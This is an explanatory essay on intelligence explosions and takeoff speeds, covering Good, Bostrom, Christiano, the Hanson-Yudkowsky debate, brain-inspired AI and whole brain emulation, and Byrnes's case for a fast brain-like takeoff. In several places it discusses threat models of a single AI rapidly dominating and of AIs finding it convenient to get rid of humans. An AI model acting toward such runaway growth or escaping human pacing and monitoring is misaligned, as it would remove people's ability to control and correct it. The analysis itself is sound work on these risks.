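# Could a brain-inspired AI system become a runaway superintelligence, and would gradual development prevent it?

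## What an intelligence explosion is and what gradual progress means

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months or less. The idea rests on recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. If the loop runs far enough, it could lead to superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. People who take the idea seriously disagree about how long the process would take, whether it would come in jumps, and whether it would happen within one company or across the whole economy. Many who fear an intelligence explosion want AI to develop gradually, but "gradually" has at least four meanings in this debate.

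### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could "design even better machines", and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also wrote that human survival depended on building the machine early. He thought that designers would first need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both, and the paper offered a theory of how assemblies of brain cells hold memory and meaning.

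The first step of Good's argument is hard to fault, since a machine that outdoes everyone at every intellectual task must also outdo them at designing machines. But that step yields only one better machine, and an explosion requires a long series of them. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good only implies the repetition, in which a first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on. The argument doesn't show that the tenth improvement will come as easily as the first, or how long each will take. Good also starts from a more capable machine than necessary, because AI can speed up AI research long before it surpasses anyone at everything. Ord therefore uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly, to include cases where humans still do almost all the work, cases where they do none, and loops whose gains quickly fizzle out. Recursive self-improvement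 in this sense can happen without an explosion.

The transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence is called takeoff. Cotton-Barratt and Ord define its speed as the time between the first AI near human level and one that far exceeds people in almost all areas. They also allow a different endpoint, a world where AI does almost all economically productive work, and the two endpoints could be years apart. Definitions of an intelligence explosion vary too. In one version, AI takes over most research and development, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) reports in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* that 53% of machine-learning researchers in a 2023 survey gave this version at least even odds.

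Most of the present debate concerns large language models (LLMs), the dominant kind of AI in 2026. An LLM is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first phase of training, the model assigns probabilities to the next word, or piece of a word, in a passage of text. A procedure compares these probabilities with the actual text and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. After trillions of predictions, the model can continue almost any text sensibly. In the second phase, it attempts tasks such as solving mathematics problems or writing software, and a human or automatic grader rewards good attempts, which makes similar attempts more likely. The computing power used for all this is called compute, and engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Running a finished model takes far less compute than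 training it, so the company that trained it can run a great many copies at once.

Models improve partly because developers buy more chips and partly because they find better methods. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance about threefold a year. Together, these made a year's progress equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in compute. Making more chips requires factories that take years to build, whereas a better algorithm can spread overnight. This is why there is special interest in a software intelligence explosion, which better algorithms, data and code would drive alone, with the stock of chips roughly fixed.

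### Bostrom's relation

Good left the pace open. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, tied it to two quantities:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort, human or machine, that goes into making a system smarter. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort.

A small example shows how much the rate of progress depends on recalcitrance. Suppose a system starts with an intelligence of 1, in arbitrary units. Its engineers supply 1 unit of effort every year, and the system adds effort equal to its own intelligence, so total effort begins at 2. If recalcitrance stays at 2, the system gains 2/2 = 1 in the first year and reaches an intelligence of 2. Total effort is then 3, so the system gains 1.5 the next year, and the gains keep growing. If recalcitrance instead always equals the system's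 intelligence plus one, it rises exactly as fast as effort, and the system gains 1 every year.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalcitrance stays at 2 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 14.2 | 114 |
| Recalcitrance rises with intelligence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

The two systems are indistinguishable after one year, but after ten, one is ten times as intelligent as the other. The slower system has improved itself throughout and by year ten supplies more than nine-tenths of the effort, yet it advances no faster than it did in its first year. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) gives the general result. Suppose optimization power is αI + β, where I is the system's intelligence, α is the share it reinvests and β is the outside help. If recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system further, is constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises linearly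 with I, the system approaches linear growth. If recalcitrance falls as the system improves, growth is faster than exponential.

Bostrom thought that recalcitrance would probably fall, or at least hold steady, around human level, because a project could buy far more hardware, find the last missing insight, or let its system read everything people have written. Meanwhile, optimization power would rise, first because success attracts money and talent, and then because the system would do more of the work itself. He expected explosive growth after the "crossover", the point where the system becomes the main driver of its own improvement.

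The relation itself proves none of this. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to the chapter for an online reading group, points out that it is true by definition, since any rate of progress can be described as effort divided by difficulty. Bostrom offered no units for either. The argument therefore depends on his claims about how effort and difficulty will change, which the guide finds weak. It uses Google to illustrate how far away crossover is. If the company made its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spent half a percent of their working time on searches, they would save 0.05% of their time. The next improvement would then arrive 1.0005 times as fast, a feedback effect too small to notice.

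A commenter on the guide challenged the case for low recalcitrance by asking why a human-level AI that reads at enormous speed would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level. This is what happened with LLMs, whose developers trained them on much of the internet's text from the start. Reading the internet is therefore no longer one of Bostrom's sources of sudden gain, at least for systems of this kind. The objection does not rule out a sudden gain from a missing insight, or the larger claim that the system's own effort would increase greatly after crossover. Recent models replace recalcitrance with the returns to research effort, which researchers can try to measure. These returns are the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research doubles.

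Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. He judged a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one.

### Four meanings of "gradual"

On Bostrom's scale, a gradual takeoff is one that takes a long time by the calendar. Other writers use "gradual" for a takeoff without large jumps, one that many developers share, or one whose pace people deliberately set. These meanings are easy to confuse. For example, the *AI takeoff* entry in the reference pages of LessWrong, a discussion site, describes a "hard" takeoff as fast, abrupt and local, so a reader might assume that ruling out one of these traits rules out the others.

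Progress can be continuous and still fast. If a company released an improved system every week for six months, each 30% more capable than the last by some agreed measure, no single step would look like a leap, but the 26 steps would multiply to roughly a 900-fold gain. A takeoff can also be slow but discontinuous, as it would be with three enormous leaps ten years apart.

A continuous takeoff may even tend to be faster than a sharp one. Raemon, in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024), complains that people take "slow" to mean more years, when the speaker means only that progress has no sudden jumps. Raemon argues that AI contributes to AI research throughout a smooth takeoff, but contributes little until near the end of a sharp one. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes the same mechanism in stages, in which early systems speed up research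 a little, later ones speed it up much more, and near-human ones do most of the research, so the last stage is the fastest. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* deliberately uses both "slow" and "continuous". It notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, usually speaks only of a slow takeoff, and assumes that he also means a continuous one.

The best-known attempt to define "slow" precisely combines length and smoothness. In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed that a takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% today, so even a slow takeoff would be an upheaval by ordinary standards. The one-year doubling could immediately follow the four-year one, in which case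 the most dramatic part of the change would fit within five years and be "moderate" on Bostrom's scale. Under Christiano's definition, a slow takeoff gives the world a warning, because a large acceleration comes before a much larger one.

Past economic growth has nearly always passed the test. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* applies the test's general form to estimates of world output since prehistory and finds two apparent exceptions, one between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginning of farming, and one between 4,000 and 3,000 BC. The data for those millennia are sparse, so the exceptions are weak evidence.

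Christiano expected AI to pass too, reasoning that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes first and is nearly as useful. A very powerful AI would therefore transform the economy before an incredibly powerful one existed. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed this inference in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Yudkowsky noted that an hour before physicists achieved the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, they had a pile of uranium and graphite that could almost sustain one, and that this precursor changed nothing. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day also changes little if the vaccine must then wait for approval. Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay close to its usual path until an AI crossed some threshold, after which change would be abrupt. Smooth progress in a technology does not guarantee smooth effects, as Yudkowsky argued, but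 the nuclear example cannot show whether AI has such a threshold.

Economic output can jump even without a threshold. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes an economy with an AI-driven part and a part that AI does not drive. The AI part starts at a thousandth of the size of the rest and grows fivefold every year, while the rest stays the same size. Total output rises by 0.4% in the first year, 2% in the second, 10% in the third, 44% in the fourth and 154% in the fifth, although the AI part's growth rate never changes. This takeoff fails Christiano's test because the first one-year doubling begins before any four-year doubling is complete. Anyone watching only total output would have seen little before the third year.

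The third meaning, spread over many developers, concerns how power is distributed. If dozens of companies trade tools and discoveries, they may all advance very quickly without any of them pulling far ahead. A single government project could have a takeoff that lasts twenty years and still face no rival at the end. The fourth meaning concerns who decides the pace. Ord lists ways people could set it: a speed limit on capability gains per month, enforced pauses whenever systems reach certain levels, careful monitoring, and bans on some approaches. A takeoff that lasts decades only because chips are scarce is not gradual in this sense, because nobody chose the delay and nobody can count on it. Deliberate pacing can still produce sudden jumps in capability. Chips can pile up during a pause, so the first system built afterwards may be much more capable than the last one built before it.

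### One project or the whole economy

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated mainly whether a takeoff would be local or economy-wide. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is their word for a very rapid rise of a single AI.

Yudkowsky argued that writing and science made people better at solving problems but left their brains the same as those of the first farmers. If an AI could rewrite its own design, the problem solver itself would change, and each improvement would also make it better at improving itself. Below some level of ability this process would achieve nothing, just as a chimpanzee could do nothing with an instruction to redesign its brain. Above that level, Yudkowsky expected ability to rise almost vertically, and thought it possible for one AI to go from limited intelligence to superintelligence in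 under a week. A processor of the time could carry out about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and 10¹⁹ in a century, and he saw no reason why the number of steps required should fall within that fairly narrow range. Hanson was not persuaded, and the argument does seem to assume too much, because human researchers do the early work at human speed, which ties at least the beginning of the process to a human timescale.

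Hanson answered with the example of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who in 1962 proposed building computer tools that would help a team build better tools. By 1968 Engelbart's group could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If any small team was ever in a position to improve itself into dominance, it was this one, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of makers and users. A project that kept its discoveries to itself would also cut itself off from everyone else's. Even twenty deep insights in a row, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply it only about a millionfold. Hanson doubted that this would let one AI take over the world, and saw no evidence that such insights come so close together.

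Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did not improve the most important part, the engineers' own minds. But he and Hanson agreed that a group can outpace the rest of the world only to the extent that it produces its own inputs. Kaj Sotala's summary of the debate in the book compares this to Amdahl's law, a formula from computing. If a fraction f of a group's performance depends on some ability, and that ability improves n-fold, the group as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1/[(1 − f) + f/n]. With f at 0.9, even a thousandfold improvement makes the group only about ten times faster, because the remaining tenth (the chips and electricity it buys from outside, say) has not changed. A local explosion therefore needs f to be very close to 1. Yudkowsky suggested that molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical way of building things atom by atom, might let such a group do its own manufacturing.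 Hanson thought that production would stay global for the usual economic reasons.

LLMs provide some evidence for both positions. A general learning method, trained mostly on raw text, went much further than Hanson expected of simple architectures. But it relied on a huge amount of human writing and on chips from a worldwide supply chain, which fits Hanson's account of how capable systems develop better than the idea of a lone program rewriting its code.

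Hanson also expected fast change. In Yudkowsky's summary of Hanson's forecast, the economy would come to double every month instead of every sixteen years, which would make it about four thousand times larger in a year. This is gradual only in the sense that no single project leads it. Yudkowsky objected that the AIs as a group might still leave humans behind and find it convenient to get rid of them. Hanson replied that AIs would need institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and would be wary of wrecking institutions that also protect people. The two did not reach agreement.

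Neither argument depended on how closely the AI resembled a brain. Good had expected the machine to come from understanding the brain or human thought, and some researchers still expect the decisive step to come from brain-like AGI, a general AI that learns by the same kind of algorithm as the human brain. Could an AI built on the brain's principles set off an intelligence explosion? Would developing AI gradually, under human oversight, prevent one or only delay it?

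## The kinds of brain-inspired system

People use "brain-inspired" for at least four kinds of AI work, and whether a system could set off an intelligence explosion depends on which kind it comes from. Some engineers build neuromorphic hardware, chips that save electricity with circuits that behave like neurons. Others add a single idea from neuroscience to an ordinary AI. A few groups are trying to find out how the brain itself learns, which would give them brain-like AGI. A small field, whole brain emulation, hopes to copy a particular brain in full.

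| | What it copies | What its builders must know first | What it could add to a runaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuromorphic chip | The way neurons signal | How to program and train networks of spiking circuits | Cheaper or faster running |
| AI with borrowed ideas | One mechanism at a time | Roughly what that mechanism does | Ordinary improvements to existing AI |
| Brain-like AGI | The brain's way of learning | The learning algorithm and what rewards it | A better learning algorithm |
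| Whole brain emulation | One particular brain | That brain's wiring and how its parts behave | A skilled mind that its owner can copy and speed up |

### Chips that imitate neurons

An ordinary chip spends much of its energy moving data between memory and processor. A neuromorphic chip puts the memory next to circuits that imitate neurons. In the usual design, each artificial neuron has a voltage that rises when signals arrive and leaks away when they stop. If the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron sends a brief pulse, called a spike, and resets. Circuits that receive no spikes use very little power.

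Engineers needed only a rough knowledge of neurons to build such chips. IBM's TrueNorth, from 2014, had a million artificial neurons and ran on about 70 milliwatts. Hala Point, which Intel announced in 2024, joins 1,152 chips and has up to 1.15 billion artificial neurons, which Intel compared to the number in an owl's brain. It has none of an owl's abilities because nobody knows how to connect its neurons the way an owl's are connected.

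Spiking networks are also awkward to train. LLM training works out how a tiny change in each adjustable number would change the output. But a spike either happens or doesn't, so a tiny change usually makes no difference and occasionally makes a large one. Researchers can work around this with approximations, but developers still train and run the leading LLMs on conventional AI chips.

If a neuromorphic chip ran a given AI on a tenth of the power, its owner could run ten times as many copies on the same electricity. That would speed up research a great deal once AI systems were doing most of it. But each copy would be no smarter, and factories would have to make the new chips, so neuromorphic hardware can't by itself drive a software intelligence explosion.

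### Ideas borrowed one at a time

Artificial neural networks, including those inside LLMs, began with a drastically simplified neuron that adds up its inputs. Image-recognition networks later borrowed an arrangement from the visual cortex, where cells respond to small patches of a scene and later stages combine the results. In 2015 DeepMind's program for playing Atari games stored past moments of play and trained on them again in random order, similar to how a resting rat's brain replays its route through a maze. None of these systems resembles a brain overall. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) points to the brain's great variety of cells and complex networks as possible sources of further improvement.

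Engineers can borrow an idea from the brain with only a rough understanding of what the mechanism does, and they drop their version if it doesn't help. Such ideas would probably add only modestly to a runaway. They have fed into AI for decades, so their effect is already part of the roughly threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. One of them could still turn out to be exceptional, but coming from the brain doesn't guarantee that.

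### Brain-like AGI

Nobody has built brain-like AGI. Its builders would have to know how experience changes the connections between neurons, how the arrangement of brain regions lets those changes produce general ability, and what the brain treats as a reward. They wouldn't need the detailed wiring of any adult brain, much of which reflects one person's life.

One open attempt is the Thousand Brains Project, which builds on the neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins's theory of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Hawkins proposes that the neocortex consists of many copies of one small circuit, the cortical column, and that each column learns its own models of objects. The paper *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) introduces a platform for AI and robotics that uses "the same principles as the human brain". In its first implementation, a program named Monty, a sensor moves over an object while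 a learning module records the features it detects and their relative positions. To recognise an object later, the module keeps a list of candidates and adds evidence for or against each as the sensor moves. Several modules can compare their results through a shared message format.

An LLM's training usually ends before people use it, whereas Monty can go on learning. The Thousand Brains Project's presentation *Monty's Capabilities* (2025) lists rapid and continual learning among Monty's strengths. The abilities it covers involve sensing and movement, and are very different from those needed for AI research. In the project's question session *Meet Monty 2026* (2025), people asked how the team would extend the program to abstract thought and planning, and whether it would work at larger scale. The project's *The Legend of Monty* (2025) traces the work back to 2021, and after more than four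 years these are still the questions that matter most for a runaway. Hawkins does not expect machines of this kind to cause an intelligence explosion.

Investors have lately put far more money into the search. Flourish, which the former Amazon executive Rob Williams and the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon founded in 2025, raised $500 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). Its laboratory will study cortical columns with electron microscopes, and the company reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. It aims to build a synthetic brain that runs on 50 watts or less, according to a WIRED report reproduced at length in Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*. A human brain uses about 20 watts, and a single AI training chip uses more than 30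 times that. The founders have not yet worked out how to build such a synthetic brain, but if each used 50 watts, a data centre with a gigawatt for computing could run 20 million of them.

Flapping Airplanes, another new company, raised $180 million in seed funding (Harvard Department of Statistics, *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal*, 2026). It wants to build AI with far better sample efficiency, so that learning a skill takes much less data. The company estimates that humans are 100,000 to a million times more sample-efficient than current models, according to The Decoder, and is prepared to abandon gradient descent, the procedure that trains today's networks. Core Automation, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, is also seeking methods that need less data. It is unclear whether either company's work counts as brain-like AGI, because they want to match what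 the brain achieves but could do so with an algorithm that works quite differently. The distinction would hardly matter to the risk of a runaway superintelligence if the new algorithm learned as well as a person does.

A better learning algorithm is the most worrying thing an AI could take from the brain, because if it ran well on ordinary chips, it could spread overnight like other software. The AI boom has produced an enormous stock of chips for it to run on. A stock of chips, data or knowledge that a new method can exploit at once is called an overhang. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that a brain-like learning algorithm would leap to superintelligence. If the algorithm needed special hardware, as Flourish's might, the chips would have to be manufactured first.

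### Whole brain emulation

Emulation means copying the whole brain rather than working out its principles. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) described how technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and photograph these through microscopes. Software would trace the connections between neurons, combine this map with models of how each type of neuron works, and run the result on a powerful computer. Bostrom thought this would take very sophisticated technology but no deep new theory.

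The field's founding document, *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), is a technical report that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. It states the assumptions that brain emulation depends on. Some level of detail must be enough to reproduce everything that matters without modeling every atom. Scientists must understand the components at that level well enough to simulate them, and a computer must be able to run the simulation. The emulation would also need to include some of the body, but not all of it.

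Nobody yet knows how much biological detail a brain emulation needs, which *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) treats as a central open question. Modelling neurons and synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals, may be enough, or an emulation may also need hormones, particular proteins and supporting cells called glia. The report distinguishes emulation from simulation, which can match a brain's outputs without working as the brain does. An LLM trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent a memory. A true emulation would either have the memory or say that it didn't.

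Progress has been fast on connectomes, which are maps of all the connections in a nervous system. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm *C. elegans*, whose first map appeared in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace. The largest detailed reconstruction from a mouse covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. A human sample of similar size is less than a millionth of the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that people had fully checked only 104 of its neurons.

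Brain activity is harder to capture than wiring, because researchers can take as long as they need to scan preserved tissue but must record activity from a living brain while it works. No one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution, even in *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Size is less of an obstacle, since large clusters of chips have already run simulations approaching the scale of a human brain. However, those simulations used highly simplified neurons, and nobody had the data to make them behave like a real brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

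The most complete results concern fruit flies. In 2024 a consortium published the connectome of a female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male's brain and central nervous system, which Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* says has over 166,000 neurons. Programmers soon connected the map to video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains why the results were not uploaded flies, as many people believed. In most of the demonstrations whose code was available, the connectome contributed little to the performance. The fly that appeared to play the rhythm game Beat Saber had practised a single track, made little use of what it saw, and could not play other tracks.

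Mineault also describes how a serious but very simple model turns a map into activity. Philip Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same threshold and timing, and set the strength of each connection by counting synapses:

input to neuron i = g × Σⱼ Aᵢⱼsⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, with a minus sign if j inhibits i, and sⱼ is 1 when neuron j fires and 0 otherwise. The single constant g, which the team found by trial and error, sets the strength of every synapse. Models of this type have predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. They leave out the true strength of each synapse, the delays and the electrical differences between neurons.

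In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a simulated fly brain of 139,255 neurons to a virtual body, which walked, turned and groomed its antennae. *The Fly in the Machine* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) points out that this fly cannot form a memory. In the equation above, A and g never change, so experience cannot alter the connections. A human emulation with this defect might keep old memories but could not learn a new technique, so it would be useless for a long research project.

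Lifelike behaviour is also weak evidence that a model has captured a brain. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) attached the connectome of a worm to the simulated body of a fly. They trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the creature walked like a real fly, even though worms have no legs. In *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, 许 (2026) describes a stricter approach, which scientists at the Janelia Research Campus in the United States presented in November. They connected the fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract them, and its bristles to the matching sensory neurons. When they prompted the model to turn, certain neurons showed activity patterns like those in living flies, and activating these neurons made the model turn. Checking the model's neural activity as well as its movements gives better evidence, but the model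 is still far from a complete emulation of a fly.

A working human emulation could contribute to a runaway as soon as it existed. If it emulated an excellent chip designer, its owner could make a thousand copies instead of training a thousand people, and could run each copy faster on better hardware. LLMs can already be copied easily, but an emulation would also have a complete set of human skills, including any that LLMs still lack.

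### Cases that don't fit neatly

Suppose a company gives an LLM a memory modelled on the hippocampus and a planner modelled on the frontal lobes. The result is AI with borrowed ideas, because the system still gets most of its ability from predicting text and from rewarded practice. If it instead learned mainly through that memory, and could pick up a new profession from a few months' experience much as a person does, it would be closer to brain-like AGI. No sharp line separates the two kinds, but how a system gains new skills is a better guide than what its parts are called.

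*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) places a simulation of a typical human brain, not copied from a particular person, between emulation and AI that loosely follows the brain. The simulation would have no education, so it couldn't do useful research until it had learned. It belongs with brain-like AGI in an assessment of runaway risk.

Bostrom's book uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that can do everything a human intellect can, only much faster, and *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a set of reader's notes, adopts the term. An emulation running at 100 times human speed would do a year of thinking in under four days and complete a five-year doctorate in about eighteen. It would easily beat its biological original at nearly any purely intellectual task if both had the same deadline, though it would do no better if both had the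 same amount of thinking time. An intelligence explosion depends on how much gets done in a given period of calendar time, so the fast emulation counts as superintelligent for purely intellectual work.

Thinking 100 times faster would speed up laboratory work by much less. If half of a project's time goes to thinking and half to experiments that can't be sped up, the formula from the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate gives an overall speedup of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or just under two times.

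### Bostrom's warning about partly understood brains

Bostrom worried that attempts to emulate a brain would first produce "neuromorphic AI". In the 2014 article, this means software that takes elements from biology without being fully realistic, so it includes brain-like AGI and doesn't require special chips. Long before anyone could copy a whole brain, researchers would learn how some of its parts work. Programmers could combine those parts with ordinary AI methods and get a powerful system without knowing why it worked. Bostrom compared this to passing an exam by copying a classmate's answers. A faithful emulation would at least inherit human values, but a powerful patchwork might not. Bostrom therefore preferred AI designed from mathematical principles, which its builders would have to understand.

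Eth accepts that the patchwork is the most dangerous outcome but still argues for trying to develop emulation first. Emulated people would find it hard to improve themselves quickly, because the brain is messy and limits what they could change. They would also start at human level, in a world that already had seven billion human minds. They could use their speed to work on the safety of the more powerful AI that would follow. To keep the patchwork from arriving first, Eth recommends developing nanoscale probes that record inside living synapses, because emulation needs this fine detail, whereas neuromorphic AI needs a conceptual understanding of how the brain works.

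The recommendation is the weakest part of this reply. Eth also says that such probes could reveal the structure and function of neural circuits, which is information that someone building neuromorphic AI would want. It is also not certain that emulation would bring a slow takeoff. *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's guide to a later chapter of Bostrom's book, lists possible reasons for a slow takeoff, such as less efficient use of hardware, but adds that progress in emulation might be unusually abrupt. An almost complete emulation might be of little use, and the finished one could start work in thousands of copies.

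Flourish now intends to look for AI methods by examining brain tissue with the type of microscope that connectome researchers use. Bostrom feared that people would find such methods by accident. The fly results give some reason to think that finding them will be difficult. Researchers have a complete map of a fly's wiring, but it has not revealed how mammals learn. Mineault notes that wiring determines much more of a fly's behaviour than it does in the mammalian cortex, where learning matters more.

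The alternative to neuromorphic AI has also changed since 2014, when Bostrom compared it with mathematically designed systems that their builders would understand. LLMs arrived first, and their developers don't fully understand them either, so copying a partly understood brain is no longer the only likely route to a powerful and poorly understood AI. How much danger neuromorphic AI adds depends largely on whether the brain's learning algorithm is far better than the ones already in use.

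## The argument that a brain-like learning algorithm would leap to superintelligence

Steven Byrnes thinks the brain's learning algorithm is far better than anything AI companies use, and that whoever discovers it will have superintelligence within about two years. He expects the discovery to come from a small group while almost everyone else is focused on LLMs. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guessed it was probably 5 to 25 years away. He estimates that more than 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance disagree with him and expect LLMs to improve smoothly until they become superintelligent.

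His argument has five premises:

1. The human cortex runs a largely uniform learning algorithm, simple enough for a small genome to specify.
2. LLMs lack this algorithm and will never become superintelligent.
3. An AI that learns without imitating human text will seem irrelevant until it is nearly a general intelligence.
4. From that point, superintelligence is perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research away.
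5. That research will take somewhere between no time at all and two years.

Byrnes says an AI "seems irrelevant" while it can do no valuable intellectual work beyond what LLMs already do and few people see it as a path to AGI. It might still run some factory robots or win a few benchmarks. He expects its developers to reach superintelligence before they finish testing the system, let alone sell it. He thinks training would be cheap, so they would have little need for revenue, and an engineer could always gain more by improving the system than by preparing it for customers. World output would not have time to double over a four-year period first, so this takeoff would not be slow by Christiano's definition.

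### A simple algorithm in the cortex

Byrnes describes the cortex as 100 million repetitions of a small unit, each with about six layers of neurons. The connections between neurons start out more or less random, and experience shapes them. The genome is small, so the procedure that shapes them can't be very complicated. Yet this one design produced farming, science and rockets, none of which had much to do with survival on the African savannah.

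Byrnes uses industrial design to illustrate what such an algorithm would mean for AI. He thinks nobody will need to adapt AI to each new industry. A person who wants to become an industrial designer learns how, without anyone redesigning their brain first, and he expects a copy of a brain-like AGI to do the same. By contrast, many economists expect human engineers to do the adapting, and many LLM researchers expect AI systems to take it over.

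The size of the genome gives this premise less support than it seems to. A commenter on the post estimated that the part that codes for the brain is about a megabyte. A megabyte can hold a computer program of some 25,000 lines, which could contain a great many separate inventions. A short algorithm can also take a long time to discover. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, pointed out in a reply to the post that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, but that researchers needed many years to develop it.

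One objection is that if a much better algorithm existed, someone would already have found it, given how much money is at stake. Byrnes associates this objection with Christiano's side of the debate in Yudkowsky and Christiano. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much profit at stake, but lists a few inventions that could have come years earlier, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also compares the missing algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, which mathematicians had failed to find by 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. He notes that many proofs look simple and elegant in hindsight even though they took a great deal of work to discover.

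Alternatively, AI researchers may already have most of the brain's algorithm. One commenter quoted Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who knows neuroscience well, as writing that machine-learning models have "cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter added that several designs quite unlike the Transformer, the network design behind most LLMs, perform about as well. This could mean that data and compute matter more than the choice of algorithm, or that all these designs have the same weakness.

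Byrnes answers that neuroscientists have dozens of contradictory theories about what the cortex's layers do, and that simulations based on them are toy models. If any of the theories were correct and complete, a simulation of it could learn to do whatever people do. This is good evidence that nobody has a finished theory of the cortex, but weaker evidence that LLMs lack the main principle, since two systems could learn in much the same way and still differ in their experience, size or other parts.

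### Whether imitation limits LLMs

A better algorithm would matter much less if LLMs became superintelligent first. In 2025 Byrnes replied that they never would, whatever extra training or tools their developers gave them. He declined to argue the point, but gave the example that people can start a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue, while AI systems could not come close to doing this without human help.

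Byrnes supplies much of the missing argument in his later writing. An LLM quickly gains a wide range of abilities by learning to predict human text, but Byrnes thinks this kind of imitation has a natural limit at what people already know. In the second phase of training, reinforcement learning, the model practices for reward, which could in principle take it beyond human knowledge. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much of an LLM's ability comes from each phase.

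Byrnes's *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026) gives several reasons to attribute LLMs' abilities mainly to imitation. One is that reinforcement learning provides very little information for the compute it uses. If a model writes a 10,000-word solution and an automatic grader marks it right or wrong, the model learns at most one bit from that grade. Training on 10,000 words of ordinary text would correct the model's prediction at every word. Byrnes estimates that even if reinforcement learning used half of all training compute, it might supply only 0.01% of the information.

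He also cites experiments by Yue and colleagues in 2025. When a model could solve a problem after reinforcement learning, the same model without it could usually solve the problem too, if it had something like a thousand tries. Byrnes turns this into a rough calculation. Imagine that an untrained network would succeed at some task once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, that imitation raises the chance to 0.1%, and that reinforcement learning raises it to 90%. If every doubling of the chance counts as one bit, then

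imitation: log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻¹⁰⁰) ≈ 322 bits

reinforcement learning: log₂(0.9 / 0.001) ≈ 10 bits

The numbers are invented, but they show why he compares reinforcement learning to an elephant and imitation to Mount Everest. Consistent with this, an interpretability study, which examined what happens inside the models, found that reinforcement learning mainly taught them when to use reasoning methods they already had, such as backtracking or checking an assumption. *RL in Name Only?* argues that developers' mathematical description of the task is usually so simple, with each state being just the text so far, that the task hardly requires reinforcement learning.

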